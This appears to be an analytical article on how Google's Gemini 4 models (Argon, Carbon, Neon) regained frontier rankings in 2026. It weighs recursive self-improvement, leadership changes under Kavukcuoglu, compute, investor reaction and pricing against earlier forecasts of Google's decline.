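Kan and colleagues mainly blamed Google's slow, bureaucratic and timid culture. Of their explanations, this one held up worst, since Google released four models in seven weeks. They had also told clients in July that Google lacked the "religious conviction" needed for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better ones. Kavukcuoglu now credits that method for Gemini's progress.

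They were right that Google was losing important researchers, but Gemini 4 is a poor test of how much their loss matters. Google was already training it in July, while Dean and Vinyals were still there, and Shazeer had left only the month before. Any harm to Gemini from losing them is more likely to appear in models that Google designs without them.

Their argument about computing power was half right. They predicted that Google Cloud's growth would exceed 100% a year, and it reached 103% in the third quarter. They also assumed that Cloud's success had to mean failure for Gemini, which has been wrong so far but could still prove correct, because the largest TPU deliveries are yet to come.

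Kan and colleagues also thought Meta and SpaceX's AI division would probably have better models than Google by the end of the year. Meta did have a better model in early September. But on 18 November, Neon ranked ahead of both companies' models and behind only one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Meta and SpaceX could still pass Google before the year ends, though Meta's best model was about 11 points behind.

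The article considered whether new leaders could help Google recover by starting afresh and perhaps buying a startup such as Thinking Machines, but put the odds of this working at "basically zero". Google hired Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, later that month, though probably too late to have much influence on Argon.

There was better evidence for a forecast in August. FutureSearch pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both gone straight to first place on the same index, with 3.1 Pro leading by four points. Two cases aren't many, but they suggested that Google could jump a long way with a new generation of models. FutureSearch also noted that Google's best models were then about 15 points behind the leaders. SemiAnalysis judged that Google was at the low point of its release cycle, with small Flash models competing against its rivals' flagships.

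The results also partly support both sides of the disagreement among Google's employees about Gemini 4. Gemini 4 did reach the frontier, but Argon and Carbon were still slightly behind the best models in coding.

### What Kavukcuoglu credited

In an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed the leap in Gemini's abilities and the faster releases to recursive self-improvement. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he didn't say how large the effect was, and that his remarks don't mean Gemini can develop its successor by itself.

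Google had published related figures in October. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Google engineers using Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Google also reported that one of its small Gemma models ran 2.85 times as fast after work with Argon. These are examples of AI helping to build AI, but they come from the company selling the model, and more code doesn't always mean more progress. Because these gains depended on Argon, they can't explain how Google made it and can at most help explain the models that followed.

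Kavukcuoglu also praised Sergey Brin, who he said works alongside the researchers every day and gives them extra focus and motivation. Brin may well have helped, but he was already directly involved in the coding effort in April, so the August change didn't cause his involvement.

The reception of the new models also lifted employees' morale and let them boast again to friends at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Acento, which carries the interview in Spanish. Gemini researchers said they had kept the SemiAnalysis article on their desks as motivation, and demanded a retraction once Google was back at the top of the rankings.

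This fits the account of Fortune's sources, who said that the models first ran into trouble and morale then fell. Better models seem to have raised morale again, but they didn't resolve the dispute over military work, since Kirsch and Liguori resigned after Google announced Argon.

Kavukcuoglu denied that a big change had suddenly made everything good. He said that six or seven months earlier, the lab had identified the investments it needed and made the right bets, which then succeeded one by one. Counting back from 29 November puts those decisions between about 29 April and 29 May, when Hassabis was still CEO and the leadership change was more than two months away.

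### What that leaves for the new structure to explain

Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely and may have misremembered the month, but other evidence also places the important decisions before August. By April, Google had formed its coding strike team and a new coding team at DeepMind. In July it said publicly that it was pre-training Gemini 4 and would release new models and updates almost every month, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Google had therefore planned the autumn's rapid releases before Hassabis changed jobs.

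Some of the research was even older. Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* quotes Kavukcuoglu telling Google's Logan Kilpatrick in an interview that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back "like a year or more". He said the lab first had to learn how to train an agent that can really work on software, and that progress sped up after that. He was describing gradual progress on a hard problem, which takes time under any chief executive.

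Kavukcuoglu has reasons to favour this account. He was already chief AI architect in the spring, so he gets credit for good decisions made then as well as for those made since August. It also spares him from criticising Hassabis, with whom he still works. But he didn't credit the reorganisation, even though doing so would have helped him justify it as the new boss.

If Kavukcuoglu was already running model development, he was in charge both when Google failed to produce a good 3.5 Pro and when it succeeded with Gemini 4, so a change of person doesn't explain the improvement. He stopped reporting to Hassabis between the two models, but Google also started a much larger training run and put more people and computing power into coding. The larger run and added resources are more likely to have improved the model than the new reporting line.

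Google announced Argon eight weeks after the change, so the new structure had little time to affect it. The new structure may have made the last stages easier, though. Kavukcuoglu could use the authority of both his jobs to settle arguments over chips, and having one person clearly in charge of Gemini may have made it simpler to drop 3.5 Pro and concentrate on its successor.

Carbon is more likely than Argon to have benefited from the new structure, because Google announced it 12 weeks after the change and it scored nine points higher. The two models have the same standard price per token and cost almost the same per task, so Carbon may be a model of similar size with further training. Google could have done much of that work after 5 August. But it hasn't explained how the two models are related, and nobody can know whether Carbon would have arrived later if Hassabis had stayed CEO. Two earlier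 Pro models reached first place while he was CEO.

The generation after Gemini 4 will be a fairer test. It will probably be the first that Google plans from the start under the new structure, and without Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals.

### Investors and customers

In October, Google took first place with Carbon, and Alphabet's share price had its worst one-day fall. The Financial Times attributed the fall to investors' doubts about the company's plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026, but Alphabet had already announced roughly that amount in July.

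The disappointing revenue and the larger cash outflow were new in October, so investors seem to have worried about whether the spending would pay for itself. A better model isn't enough to show that it would, since developing the model is one of the costs.

Google's executives hope the new models will win back users and increase profits, amid fears that AI is taking business from Google's search engine without replacing the lost revenue. The third-quarter results couldn't show whether the models were succeeding, because the quarter ended on the day Google announced Argon. Google Cloud grew strongly that quarter, when Google's best model was still a Flash model. The fourth quarter will be the first to include sales of Gemini 4.

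Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that since its release Neon had set daily records for customer use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. He refused to give user numbers or market shares, saying it was too early, but called the first signs very strong. Growing products often break their own records, so this doesn't show whether Google is taking customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

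He also said that people don't hesitate to switch to something that works better. If so, this is a problem for Google as well as an opportunity, because both of its main competitors had higher-ranked models at the time.

Discounts make the early demand even harder to judge, because Google sold Argon and Carbon at half price until the end of November. Even so, in Artificial Analysis' tests at launch, Argon cost 2.7 times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and scored only one point higher, whereas in May Google's main selling point had been low cost.

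Neon partly fixed this. It cost 25% less per token than Carbon's standard price and finished a typical task in about 21 minutes, compared with Carbon's 36. If customers return to Google in large numbers, Neon is a more likely reason than Carbon, which briefly led the rankings.

### Hassabis since August

Hassabis seems to have moved away from Gemini, as he promised in his August memo. He still runs Isomorphic Labs and has focused publicly on AGI, while Kavukcuoglu signed Google's announcements of Argon, Hydrogen and Neon.

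His influence on safety is harder to judge. The release of Carbon resembled the first, voluntary stage of the framework he published in July. Google emphasised its work with the US government on screening and testing Carbon, Tom's Hardware reported, and gave the model to cyber defenders before other customers.

There is no evidence that Hassabis arranged this. Google also had another reason to cooperate, because the government had already delayed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.
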